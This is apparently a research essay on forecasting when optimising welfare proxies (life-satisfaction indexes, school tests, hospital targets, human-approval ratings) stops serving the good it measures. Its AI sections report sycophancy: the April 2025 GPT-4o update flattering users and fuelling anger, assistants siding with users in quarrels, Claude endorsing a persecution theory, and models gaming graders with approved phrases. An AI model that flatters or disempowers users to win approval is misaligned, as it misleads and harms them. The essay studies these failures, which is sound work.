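Suppose someone is choosing between careers in music and nursing and considers neither better than the other. They needn't consider the two equally good. If they did, an extra £100 a year for the musician would settle the choice, and it might not. A single number for each option can't represent this attitude, because either one number is higher or the two are equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing each option by a range of numbers, or by a separate number for each of the person's values.

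Some forecasts still hold after this change. A policy that makes people worse off in every respect they care about is still worse, and Neth's condition for predicting harm allows for an incomplete ranking. But nobody can forecast exactly how much good a measure will do if there is no fact about how people's gains compare with their losses.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather align each AI system with standards that suit its social role, negotiated by the people affected. Those people might agree, for instance, that an assistant must not flatter its users. Inspectors could check for flattery without a theory of welfare, and violations of such a rule are much easier to predict than a fall in G. However, following the agreed standards isn't guaranteed to make lives better, so a government that cares about welfare would still be relying on a proxy.

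The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives preferences a more modest role. He holds that satisfying preferences "can serve as evidence of well-being", whichever theory of welfare is true (quoted in Gil Hersch's *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*). It is good evidence when people pursue their own interests and judge reasonably well what will serve them.

A measure based on preferences is likely to fail when people choose for someone else's sake or are misled. If a woman works nights to pay for her brother's treatment, her choice reveals little about what is good for her. If a company increases demand for a product by misleading its customers, their purchases become worse evidence of welfare as sales rise. A ministry could therefore monitor whether people are well informed and free from manipulation, and expect the measure to fail when they aren't, even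 without measuring the good itself.

Sarch (2015) objects that defenders of this approach still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of welfare, or at least the best available. Checking how reliable these preferences are requires some other evidence about welfare. Such evidence is easy to find when all theories of welfare agree, as they do about treating a painful infection. When they disagree, choosing which evidence to check preferences against can mean choosing a theory, and Hersch notes that policymakers may have turned to preferences to avoid that choice.

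Some philosophers still hold the stronger view that Hausman rejects. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* treats welfare as the satisfaction of informed preferences. On that theory, a perfect measure of informed preferences could never diverge from welfare, and a forecaster would only have to predict how far people's actual preferences differ from informed ones.

### When a measure changes what people value

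A measure can also change the good it stands for. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple on holiday who refused to join a friend at the opera because it wouldn't add enough steps to their Fitbits, and who cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily step targets. Value capture happens when someone with rich or still-forming values encounters a simplified version of them, often a number from an institution, and lets it dominate their decisions without adapting it.

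Capture begins when a number replaces a person's reasons for using it. Someone who counts steps to get healthier, and checks after a few months whether it is working, is using a proxy but remains in control. *Value capture*, a forum note on Nguyen's paper, contrasts capture with ordinary cases of Goodhart's law, in which people optimise a flawed measure but still care about what it stands for.

To see how this affects a forecast, suppose a woman values fitness and friendship equally, and her welfare is the average of her scores for the two, each on a scale from 0 to 10. She starts with 4 for fitness and 8 for friendship. After a year of chasing step counts, she has 9 for fitness and 2 for friendship, and now cares only about fitness.

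| Values used to judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Her original values | 6 | 5.5 |
| Her new values | 4 | 9 |

A forecast that she would be harmed was right by her original values but wrong by her new ones, and more data about her preferences won't settle which values to use. A hedonist could ask whether she enjoys her life more than she did before, but a preference theorist has to decide which preferences count.

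Nguyen argues that people live better when they adjust their values in response to experience, and that capture stops them from doing so. This argument doesn't require treating the original values as the correct ones. Nguyen took up rock climbing, tried to advance up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. Nguyen enjoyed climbing only after switching to a different goal, which was to find elegant climbs and do them gracefully. Someone captured by the difficulty scale would have ignored the misery or taken it as a reason to train harder. Nguyen thinks people tend to overlook what they lose through capture, but doesn't claim that it is always wrong, since a ready-made goal can be very motivating.

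This account helps predict which measures will capture people. Clear numbers that look like scores are the most tempting, and institutions produce many of them because they need to compare distant cases. Medieval English officials could measure land in hides, the amount needed to support a family, but only someone with local knowledge could say how big a hide was. An acre is the same size everywhere, which suits a central bureaucracy but reveals less about what the land is worth to the people living on it. A national welfare index must also be uniform, so it can't be adjusted to what each town or person has learned about living well.

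Capture doesn't require rewards, either. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's account of the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. The committee behind it warned loudly that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. No concrete benefits depended on a country's rank, but governments became intent on raising theirs anyway.

Detecting capture is harder than predicting it, because people may keep describing their values in the same words. An academic might still claim to care about truth while judging every paper by its citations. Nguyen calls this application capture, and a survey of academics' stated values would not detect it.

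Preferences also change without any metric. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) separates them into momentary wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values, and reviews evidence that all four change over time. Asking about preferences can change them too. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the odds are the same. Their answers also depend on whether a researcher asks them to choose between, rate or price the options. People may therefore have no settled preference before they are asked.

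A forecast based on human ratings assumes that the raters' standards will stay the same while the optimiser works, but an AI assistant that talks to its users every day could easily change them. Kanwal and Tran would therefore judge such systems by how they influence people's preferences over time. They want people to endorse any changes on reflection, with accurate beliefs and without manipulation. Endorsement can't be the only test, because people may endorse a change only because the system has already changed them. A forecaster who accepts this approach has to predict how an optimiser will change people's judgement as well as their circumstances.

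The government's life-satisfaction survey has the same problem. If residents come to care about their country's place in the satisfaction table, good results will please them, and the next survey will record their pleasure as a further improvement in their lives.

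## What happened when welfare measures became policy targets

The economists Dan Benjamin, Kristen Cooper, Ori Heffetz and Miles Kimball predicted how a life-satisfaction target would go wrong. They were replying to a proposal by Frijters, Clark, Krekel and Layard that governments make well-being their goal. The prediction is not in the published reply, but Kimball posted it online in *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law*.

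Suppose people care more about the future, foreigners or what money can buy than their life-satisfaction scores reflect. A government that maximises the average score on a fixed budget may then spend too little on education, foreign aid or income support, because a pound spent there raises the score less than a pound spent elsewhere. This can happen even if every official is honest. As the neglected things get worse, the score also becomes a less reliable guide to what people want.

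The forecast identifies a kind of failure and where to look for it, but not when it will happen. The explicit definition is the faulty layer, because life satisfaction is not quite what people care about. The What Works Centre for Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* recommends the life-satisfaction question partly because it doesn't assume what matters to people. The four economists reply, in effect, that choosing satisfaction as the target already makes such an assumption.

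They take G to be what people would choose if fully informed, clear-headed and unbiased. A hedonist could reject that standard and say that people who choose a salary that makes them less happy have chosen badly.

### The choice experiments

*What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) presented 2,699 people in the United States with hypothetical choices from a set of 13 scenarios. In one scenario, one job pays $80,000 and allows 7.5 hours of sleep, and the other pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and allows only 6 hours of sleep. Most respondents said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied.

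If people wanted only happiness, the two answers would always match. On average they matched 83 per cent of the time, but the mismatches mostly went in one direction. The table shows the results for the two jobs.

| Sample | Same answer to both | Happier with sleep, chose income | Happier with income, chose sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in a Denver waiting room | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| National telephone sample | 92% | 7% | 1% |
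| Cornell students | 75% | 23% | 1% |

In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, such as time with friends or a shorter commute, people favoured money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. As a check on the method, the students also chose between an apple and an orange. Only 5 per cent of those choices conflicted with their happiness predictions, in no consistent direction.

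Among the students, a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status also helped to explain choices, but each mattered much less than expected happiness. Expected happiness alone explained 38 per cent of the variation in choices, and adding eleven other aspects of life raised this to only 41 per cent. In the Denver sample, life satisfaction did best, conflicting with choice 11 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for each of two happiness questions. A happiness or satisfaction question is therefore a fairly good guide to what people want, at least before anyone tries to optimise the answers.

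These choices were hypothetical, and asking each person both questions may have encouraged different answers. In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2013) therefore studied a real decision by surveying 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospital training programmes they wanted to join. The national matching system gives students good reason to rank honestly, and most think about the decision for months.

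The students rated their top four programmes on nine features and predicted how happy and satisfied they would be at each. Benjamin and colleagues estimated the weight students gave each feature, first from their rankings of the programmes and then from their predicted well-being. The weights based on predicted well-being were too low for prestige and the wishes of the student's partner, and too high for social life. The median error in a feature's weight was 63 per cent when students predicted where their life would stand between the worst and best possible, and 99 per cent when they predicted their happiness during training.

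Yet when the worst-to-best question favoured one programme over another, the student had ranked that programme higher 80 per cent of the time. Both results can be true because many programmes differ enough that wrong weights don't change their order. A ministry choosing between two ready-made programmes would often pick the one people prefer.

Redesigning programmes to raise the score is riskier. Suppose people value prestige and social life equally, but the survey gives prestige only 0.4 times the weight of social life. Trading one unit of prestige for half a unit of social life then raises the score by 0.1 and lowers G by 0.5. A ministry that searches hard for ways to raise the score will find many such trades.

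### Finding better weights

*Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) tries to estimate the right weights directly. About 4,600 Americans chose between imaginary options that differed in two to six aspects of life, picked at random from a list of 113. The overall well-being of oneself and one's family ranked first, followed by family happiness and health. Life satisfaction came 11th, and how happy one feels came 39th.

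Respondents also voted between imaginary national policies. Freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power came first, while the level of GDP ranked below at least 88 other aspects. A government that replaced GDP with life satisfaction would therefore still rely on a partial measure.

A larger study, *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), collected more than a million choices from 3,358 people. They valued one more point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 100, about twice as much as one more point of the average aspect. For aspects of family well-being, financial security and health, they typically valued one more point 5 to 20 times as much as one more point of the average aspect. Neither sample was representative of the country.

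The studies give conflicting results on status. Medical students gave prestige more weight when they ranked programmes than when they predicted their happiness, but status came near the bottom in both surveys of imaginary options. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that respondents to the earlier survey reported the preferences they would like to have. An index built on such answers would give little weight to status, even though people pursue it in practice. Whether that makes the index better or worse depends on which preferences count towards G.

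### How people use the scale

Even with the right weights, a survey can mismeasure wellbeing. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2019), in *Self-reported wellbeing indicators are a valuable complement to traditional economic indicators*, point out that American women reported less happiness in 2006 than in 1972, although their lives had improved on many objective measures. One possible reason is that women now face higher expectations. The scale also has a maximum, so someone who already answers 10 can't report an improvement.

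*Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) examines how differently people use rating scales. About 3,350 people rated things that should get the same answer from everyone, such as the darkness of a circle. Some people gave higher numbers throughout, and some used more of the scale. They tended to do the same when rating their own lives.

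Correcting for differences in how people use survey scales hardly changed the estimated gaps in life satisfaction between demographic groups, but it changed several of the gaps in anxiety. Correcting for random error as well cut the measured variance in well-being by more than half. A government trying to narrow the gap between its most and least satisfied citizens would partly be targeting differences in how they answer surveys.

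How people use the scale might also explain why income seems to matter so little in satisfaction data. Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that many people round their answers to a few numbers on the scale, which has led researchers to underestimate the effect of income. Better statistical methods could correct that error. But rounding can't explain the choice between sleep and income, because those respondents compared two jobs directly.

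Lepinteur and a co-author re-estimated results from more than 80 papers under slightly different assumptions about how people use the well-being scale. These changes rarely affected whether something raised or lowered well-being, but they made estimates of how much one thing mattered relative to another unreliable, and a ministry needs those estimates to divide a budget.

No national government has yet based its budget on a single life-satisfaction score. New Zealand's 2019 Wellbeing Budget, the best-known attempt to put well-being first, used a wide range of indicators. So nobody can yet check the four economists' forecast, or the warning in *Well Being Public Policy Needs More Theory* (2020) that governments without a theory of what causes well-being may choose the wrong policies. There is a longer record for older targets.

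### GDP

Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income accounting, noted that such figures measure activity, not how well people are doing (What Works Centre for Wellbeing, 2020). Taking money from the poorest and giving it to the richest leaves GDP unchanged. Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, observes that macroeconomists still often look for the policy that maximises GDP over time without analysing who receives it. DICE, a leading model of climate policy, likewise uses discounted world output as its measure of social welfare.

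Kuznets's warning was about how GDP is defined, but the reported figures have also been unreliable. Luis Martínez's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022) compares official growth figures with satellite records of light at night. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies, and Martínez estimates that they overstate their annual growth by about 35 per cent. Campbell's law predicts this kind of falsification, but someone looking only for what GDP leaves out would have missed it.

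The failure Kuznets warned of is harder to measure because that requires comparing the indicator with an independent measure of welfare. Using life satisfaction as that measure may bias the comparison against income. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that traditional indicators probably overvalue income, while single-question surveys may undervalue it.

### School test scores

Researchers predicted problems with using school tests as targets well before the cases below. Campbell warned about teaching to the test in 1976. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued that paying teachers for test results would lead them to neglect what the tests don't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

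In the early 1990s, Kentucky began to reward and penalise schools for their results on a new state test. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared these results with Kentucky's scores on a federal test that carried no rewards in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998). In two years, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test but hardly changed on the federal test. Mathematics scores rose on both, but roughly four times as much on the state test. Kentucky had based its test partly on the federal one, so pupils who had learned more should have improved on both.

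Chicago introduced similar pressure in 1996. Brian Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, found that scores on the city's test rose sharply, but younger pupils did no better on a low-stakes state test. Teachers also placed more pupils in special education and spent less time on science and social studies, much as Holmström and Milgrom would have expected. Pupils learned skills specific to the test, so the instrument failed, and the definition also failed because it left out whole subjects.

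Manheim adds that people want schools to prepare pupils for work, make them curious and turn them into informed citizens, and that these aims often conflict. Two people could therefore agree on all of Jacob's findings but disagree about how much harm the policy did.

*School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (David Deming, Sarah Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) followed pupils from Texas high schools in the 1990s into adult life. When a school risked the lowest rating, its pupils' test scores rose, and they were later more likely to have a degree and earned more at 25. When a school was instead trying to reach a higher rating, its pupils gained nothing overall, and those with low scores later had much less education and lower earnings. A forecaster who had examined only the tests would have missed this difference, which came from the rule that turned scores into ratings.

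### Hospital waiting times

From 2000 the British government set maximum waits for planned treatment in England, published each hospital's figures and threatened to dismiss managers who missed the targets. Scotland had no such regime. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Carol Propper, Matt Sutton and colleagues, 2010) found that English waits fell relative to Scottish ones. It found no sign that hospitals neglected less closely watched work or sent patients home in worse health.

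Emergency departments had a separate target of dealing with nearly every patient within four hours. An unusually large number of patients left just before the limit, which usually suggests that staff are gaming the measure. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye used that spike to estimate the target's effects. Affected patients waited 19 minutes less on average. Doctors also admitted more of them to hospital, which was expensive. But deaths among affected patients fell by 14 per cent, and the evidence suggests that this was due to the shorter waits rather than the extra admissions.

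This target improved the good it stood for, as judged by an outcome it didn't measure. Waiting is dangerous for very ill people, so almost any honest way of shortening waits helped them. A forecaster could have used that fact to predict the improvement, but would have needed to know some medicine as well as the target's formula.

Other targets in the same regime did harm. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for first appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not count. At least 25 patients lost their vision. Some ambulance services falsified their response times to meet an eight-minute limit.

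### Whether anyone foresaw the failures

Researchers foresaw the kind of failure in most of these cases, often decades ahead, but were less successful at predicting where it would occur. Holmström and Milgrom's argument implied that untested parts of education would suffer, and Chicago's teachers did neglect untested subjects. A list of everything the English waiting targets left out would have included follow-up appointments, which were harmed, but also many services that apparently were not. None of the researchers predicted when the damage would begin or at what level of pressure.

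Hindsight makes the forecasts look better than they were. Manheim writes that by April 2020 it was clear how much damage poorly chosen metrics would do to the response to COVID-19, and that later studies observed this damage. But a warning that general would come true if even a few metrics failed. Suppose a government adopts 100 targets, critics warn against every one, and 20 do harm. Looking back at the 20 failures, we would find that critics had predicted them all, even though their warnings didn't distinguish the harmful targets from the other 80.

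The choice of famous cases adds to this distortion, because people are more likely to retell a failure, such as the cobra bounty, than a success, such as a target that shortened waiting times. But researchers can detect a failure only if someone has measured the outcome independently, and without that second measure a failed target can look like a success. Kentucky's inflated scores came to light because its pupils also took a federal test. The true failure rate could therefore be higher or lower than the well-known cases suggest.

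A fairer test would cover every target a government adopts over some period. Forecasters would record beforehand which outcomes they expected to suffer and by how much, and researchers would later check those outcomes using measures that nobody was rewarded for improving. The four economists have done part of this for life satisfaction by naming education, foreign aid and income support as areas that might suffer. They have not said how large the losses would be, or how hard a government would have to pursue higher life satisfaction scores before the losses appeared.

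## What happened when AI was trained on human approval

AI companies have trained their products on human approval for years, although no government has yet tried to maximise a life-satisfaction score. Chatbot developers collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or ask people which of two answers they prefer, and then adjust the model to produce answers that people rate more highly. Social media companies rank posts by predicted engagement, which is how likely a user is to like, share, reply to or linger on a post. Companies can collect these data within seconds and at little cost, but that speed is also a reason to expect problems. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that ratings from a single session favour answers that soothe the user and keep the conversation smooth, even when the user would benefit more from disagreement.

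### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. On 28 April the company began restoring the previous version.

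OpenAI trains its models by scoring each answer on several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

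Before release, the new model generally did well in offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, and the small number of users who tried it in live tests seemed to like it. Some of the experts who chat with each model before launch said that it felt "slightly off", but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discouraged it. The company released the model despite the testers' unease because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

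The live tests show how hard it can be to predict failure from human ratings. Users rated the finished model, so the tests didn't extrapolate from weak optimisation to strong optimisation. The ratings also accurately measured what users liked. They misled OpenAI because the raters shared a liking for flattery, so a larger live test would only have made the company more confident.

A forecast based on omitted features would have done better. The Model Spec asked for candour, and a thumbs-up doesn't record whether the praise in an answer was deserved. Anyone who compared the two could have predicted what would suffer. Researchers had in fact reported by 2023 that training on human feedback can encourage flattery at the expense of accuracy, as Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?*

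Nobody could have worked out from this comparison how much weight on thumbs ratings was too much. OpenAI says the signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a smaller weight might have improved the model. The sceptics were right on that narrower question, because OpenAI found the limit by exceeding it. However, the company's account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, and it includes no measurements of how the model affected users' lives.

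### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used experiments to measure some of those effects in people who ask an AI system about a quarrel. In one experiment, participants imagined themselves in the position of someone an online community had judged to be in the wrong, then read AI-written advice that either endorsed or criticised what that person had done. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past for eight turns with an assistant that the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

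The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were after sycophantic advice than after critical advice, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rating of the advice | Willingness to ask again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, 804 people | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dilemma, 801 people | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
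| Real conflict, 800 people | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Some participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of the messages written after critical advice, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent after sycophantic advice. Half the participants in the added experiment believed that a human had written the advice. They rated it more highly than did those who believed it came from an AI, but it influenced both groups equally. Many people described the sycophantic assistants as "objective" or "fair".

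A developer choosing between these two assistants by their ratings would have picked the one that made people less willing to apologise. The divergence appears even in a choice between two options, so it doesn't require strong optimisation. It is also common in commercial products. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from people whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

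A forecaster can predict the direction of this failure just from knowing who does the rating. The user rates the advice and the other person in the quarrel doesn't, so optimising for ratings doesn't reward protecting that person's interests. In an exploratory analysis, sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. PACE, applied to the users' ratings, would have correctly forecast that sycophancy raises them, but that forecast would not have helped the other person.

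The size of the damage is less certain. Cheng and colleagues compared an endorsing adviser with a critical one, and left out a neutral adviser because readers often took neutral replies as endorsement. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite. In the experiment with real conflicts, nobody established who had been in the wrong, and some relationships are better left unrepaired.

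### Three weeks with a sycophantic assistant

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic assistant felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. But they rated their satisfaction with their real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among people with the neutral assistant.

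A forecaster who knew that the ratings covered only the conversation could have guessed that users' friendships might suffer. Users did not see less of their friends, so the obvious guess, that the AI would take time from friendship, would have been wrong. The assistant seems to have changed what they compared their friends with. People with the neutral assistant felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic assistant the difference was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41 per cent of the drop in satisfaction. As with value capture, the standard by which people judged their lives may have moved while they used the optimised system.

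The drop was small, and the sycophantic assistant had no detectable effect, compared with the neutral one, on people's intellectual humility or on how well they felt other people understood them. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than a neutral conversation did. This suggests that criticism produced part of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, although blaming someone is not quite the same as refusing to apologise.

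Whether the sycophantic assistant harmed people or only served them less well than another assistant would have depends on what it is compared with. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) point out in *Optimising for Flourishing* that the trial's main estimates compare it with a neutral assistant, although some participants had no assistant. Those estimates show that people would have been more satisfied with the neutral assistant, but not that they were worse off than they would have been with no assistant.

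In a final study, 500 people tried all three assistants without being told which was which, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. A developer who recorded only the choices would treat them all as judgements of the same quality. Asking for reasons would show that the sycophantic assistant led because people found it comfortable, which would help the developer predict what more optimisation would produce.

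### How people rated disempowering conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for similar patterns in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. They count a conversation as disempowering if it leads people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Transcripts seldom reveal what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. In some conversations Claude endorsed a user's elaborate theory of persecution, and in others it wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word.

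Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 1,300 conversations had the potential to severely distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to severely distort value judgements and 1 in 6,000 to severely distort actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. A Claude model made these classifications, and more than 95 per cent were within one level of a human's judgement, a loose standard on a four-level scale.

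The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average, for every kind of distortion. When the transcript contained signs that disempowerment had actually happened, ratings were below average for distorted value judgements and actions, but still above average for false beliefs.

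Part of that fall results from the method. The researchers often identified distorted judgements and actions by the user's expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to praise it. They could identify false beliefs even when the user expressed no regret, and most people who had adopted a false belief still held it.

This difference matters for a remedy OpenAI proposed after withdrawing its update. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Asking for ratings later should help when people can discover the mistake for themselves, as when a message they sent ends a friendship, but much less when they can't. Someone who still believes in an imaginary conspiracy may remain grateful to the assistant that confirmed it. People who acted on such beliefs apparently lost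 money, damaged relationships and became isolated, which hedonists, preference theorists and objective-list theorists could all count as losses.

The view that rare large errors decide the outcome is less useful here, because a thumbs-up can't take an extreme value. A small advantage in approval would be enough to make disempowering answers more common if training rewarded it repeatedly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of answers are disempowering, and that users approve of 85 per cent of these and 80 per cent of the rest. If a developer keeps only the approved answers, the disempowering share rises to 5.3 per cent. If the developer trains the model on those answers and repeats the process, the share reaches 15 per cent after 20 rounds.

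Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected among them with a standard preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection neither substantially raised nor lowered the share of disempowering answers, even when the model picked the best of all 32, a KL distance of about 2.5. Anyone forecasting from users' raw thumbs ratings would have expected a rise. Either the preference model lacked the users' bias toward disempowering answers, or its other criteria offset that bias. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, so the result may not hold for ordinary conversations.

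The link between disempowerment and approval in real conversations could also have other explanations. Few users rate conversations, and those who do may not be typical. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. People who confide in an assistant may like it more than people who use it to fix code, although the pattern also held within each subject area.

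### Engagement and what users say they want

Social media allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can ask users about the posts an algorithm chose for them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, with 806 Twitter (now X) users recruited in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that the engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They then asked whether the user wanted to see posts like each of these.

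Overall, engagement and stated preference agreed, but only slightly. People rated the algorithm's selection 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent posts. For political posts, the two measures disagreed. People rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those posts expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the site, so it succeeded by the company's measure.

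Human ratings would have supported a good forecast in this case. A survey that asked each person about some twenty posts was enough to show that the measure worked slightly in users' favour overall but against them on politics. A forecaster would have had to analyse political posts separately, because the problem does not appear in the overall average.

What users say they want is itself a proxy. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed of the ten posts each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less hostility between political groups than the engagement-based feed, but nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Readers also saw fewer posts from their political opponents. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted posts in favour of the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply without reducing the number of posts readers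 saw from opponents. Choosing ten posts from about twenty is weak selection, however, and a platform choosing from thousands could get a very different result.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined which part of engagement causes the divergence. It compared the values that 715 American users of X said they held, such as caring or tradition, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that users followed matched the users' own values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15).

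People's likes and reposts correlated with their stated values (between 0.22 and 0.41, depending on party and type of engagement), but their replies had almost no correlation with them (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply in order to argue. Yet X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like, according to code the company published in 2023. This resembles the case Cross and colleagues analysed, in which a measure counts the right things but weights them badly. Someone with the published weights and a small survey could have predicted which way the feed would drift.

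The evidence for this explanation is thin. It comes from 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues have not tested whether replies cause the misalignment. In their replication, the promoted values agreed very slightly with those of Republicans (0.04) but still conflicted with those of Democrats (−0.20).

### Flourishing as a target

Several groups have proposed replacing approval with flourishing, a broad idea of a good life that includes health, relationships and meaning as well as happiness. No one has yet tested these proposals under optimisation.

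MIT Media Lab's *Towards Open Benchmarks for Human Flourishing with AI* reports on an October 2025 workshop where 80 experts listed 26 kinds of risk and 24 kinds of opportunity, covering reasoning and agency, curiosity and learning, and emotional and social life. They also wrote test scenarios that specify appropriate and inappropriate behaviour for a model. Such a benchmark covers risks that a thumbs-up leaves out, such as losing skills or becoming dependent. But it scores the model's behaviour in a scenario, not what happens to users afterwards, so a model could score well by learning to produce approved phrases.

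Sharma and colleagues found that their own grader sometimes judged two answers differently when both gave the same advice but one added a phrase such as "but you know best". They suggest training preference models to take account of empowerment. If a developer used a grader like this one to do that, a forecaster could predict that such phrases would become more common while the advice stayed the same.

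In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue for making flourishing an explicit aim of training. They leave defining and testing such targets largely to future research. They worry about paternalism, since a company that trains a model to promote good lives has to decide what a good life is, and they propose letting users choose the aims their assistant serves. But in Ibrahim and colleagues' final study, most people given a choice of assistants picked the sycophantic one. Laukkonen and colleagues could reply that choosing which assistant to keep talking to is different from deciding, on reflection, what kind of help one wants over the years. Nobody has yet tested whether people would choose differently if they decided in that more reflective way.

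Ruan and colleagues propose measuring people's lives directly. Their Return on Flourishing would compare how much an AI system adds to flourishing, relative to what would have happened without it, with the resources, risks and lost opportunities. It covers physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, and combines surveys with records of behaviour and circumstances. Optimisers commonly exploit an index by making large gains in one area that hide serious losses in another, and the proposal includes safeguards to prevent this.

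They say that nobody has calibrated the weights or tested the measure in a field trial or randomised evaluation, and that it is not ready to serve as a reward function. Its formula already suggests some possible problems. If a company calculated the return as a simple ratio, a gain of 1 at a cost of 1 would beat a gain of 50 at a cost of 100, so maximising it would favour small, low-cost improvements. Accurate belief is also not one of the six headings. People who had adopted false beliefs kept approving of the conversations that encouraged those beliefs, and surveys of how such people feel could miss the problem too.

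## Whether failure can be noticed in time to stop

Even if nobody can predict when pursuing a measure will start to make lives worse, a ministry could avoid most of the damage by noticing the decline and stopping. This depends on what the ministry can observe and how soon. Some proposals require knowing only whether welfare is rising or falling, while others require measuring every feature that matters.

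### Watching the direction of the good

Neth proposes what he calls "chill optimization". A planner builds the best proxy available, starts to raise it, and stops if G begins to fall. The planner then looks for a better proxy and tries again. Nobody has to know how good people's lives are, only whether they are improving. (The stopping rule based on the angle between M and G is similar, but it uses an estimate of the angle instead of observing G.)

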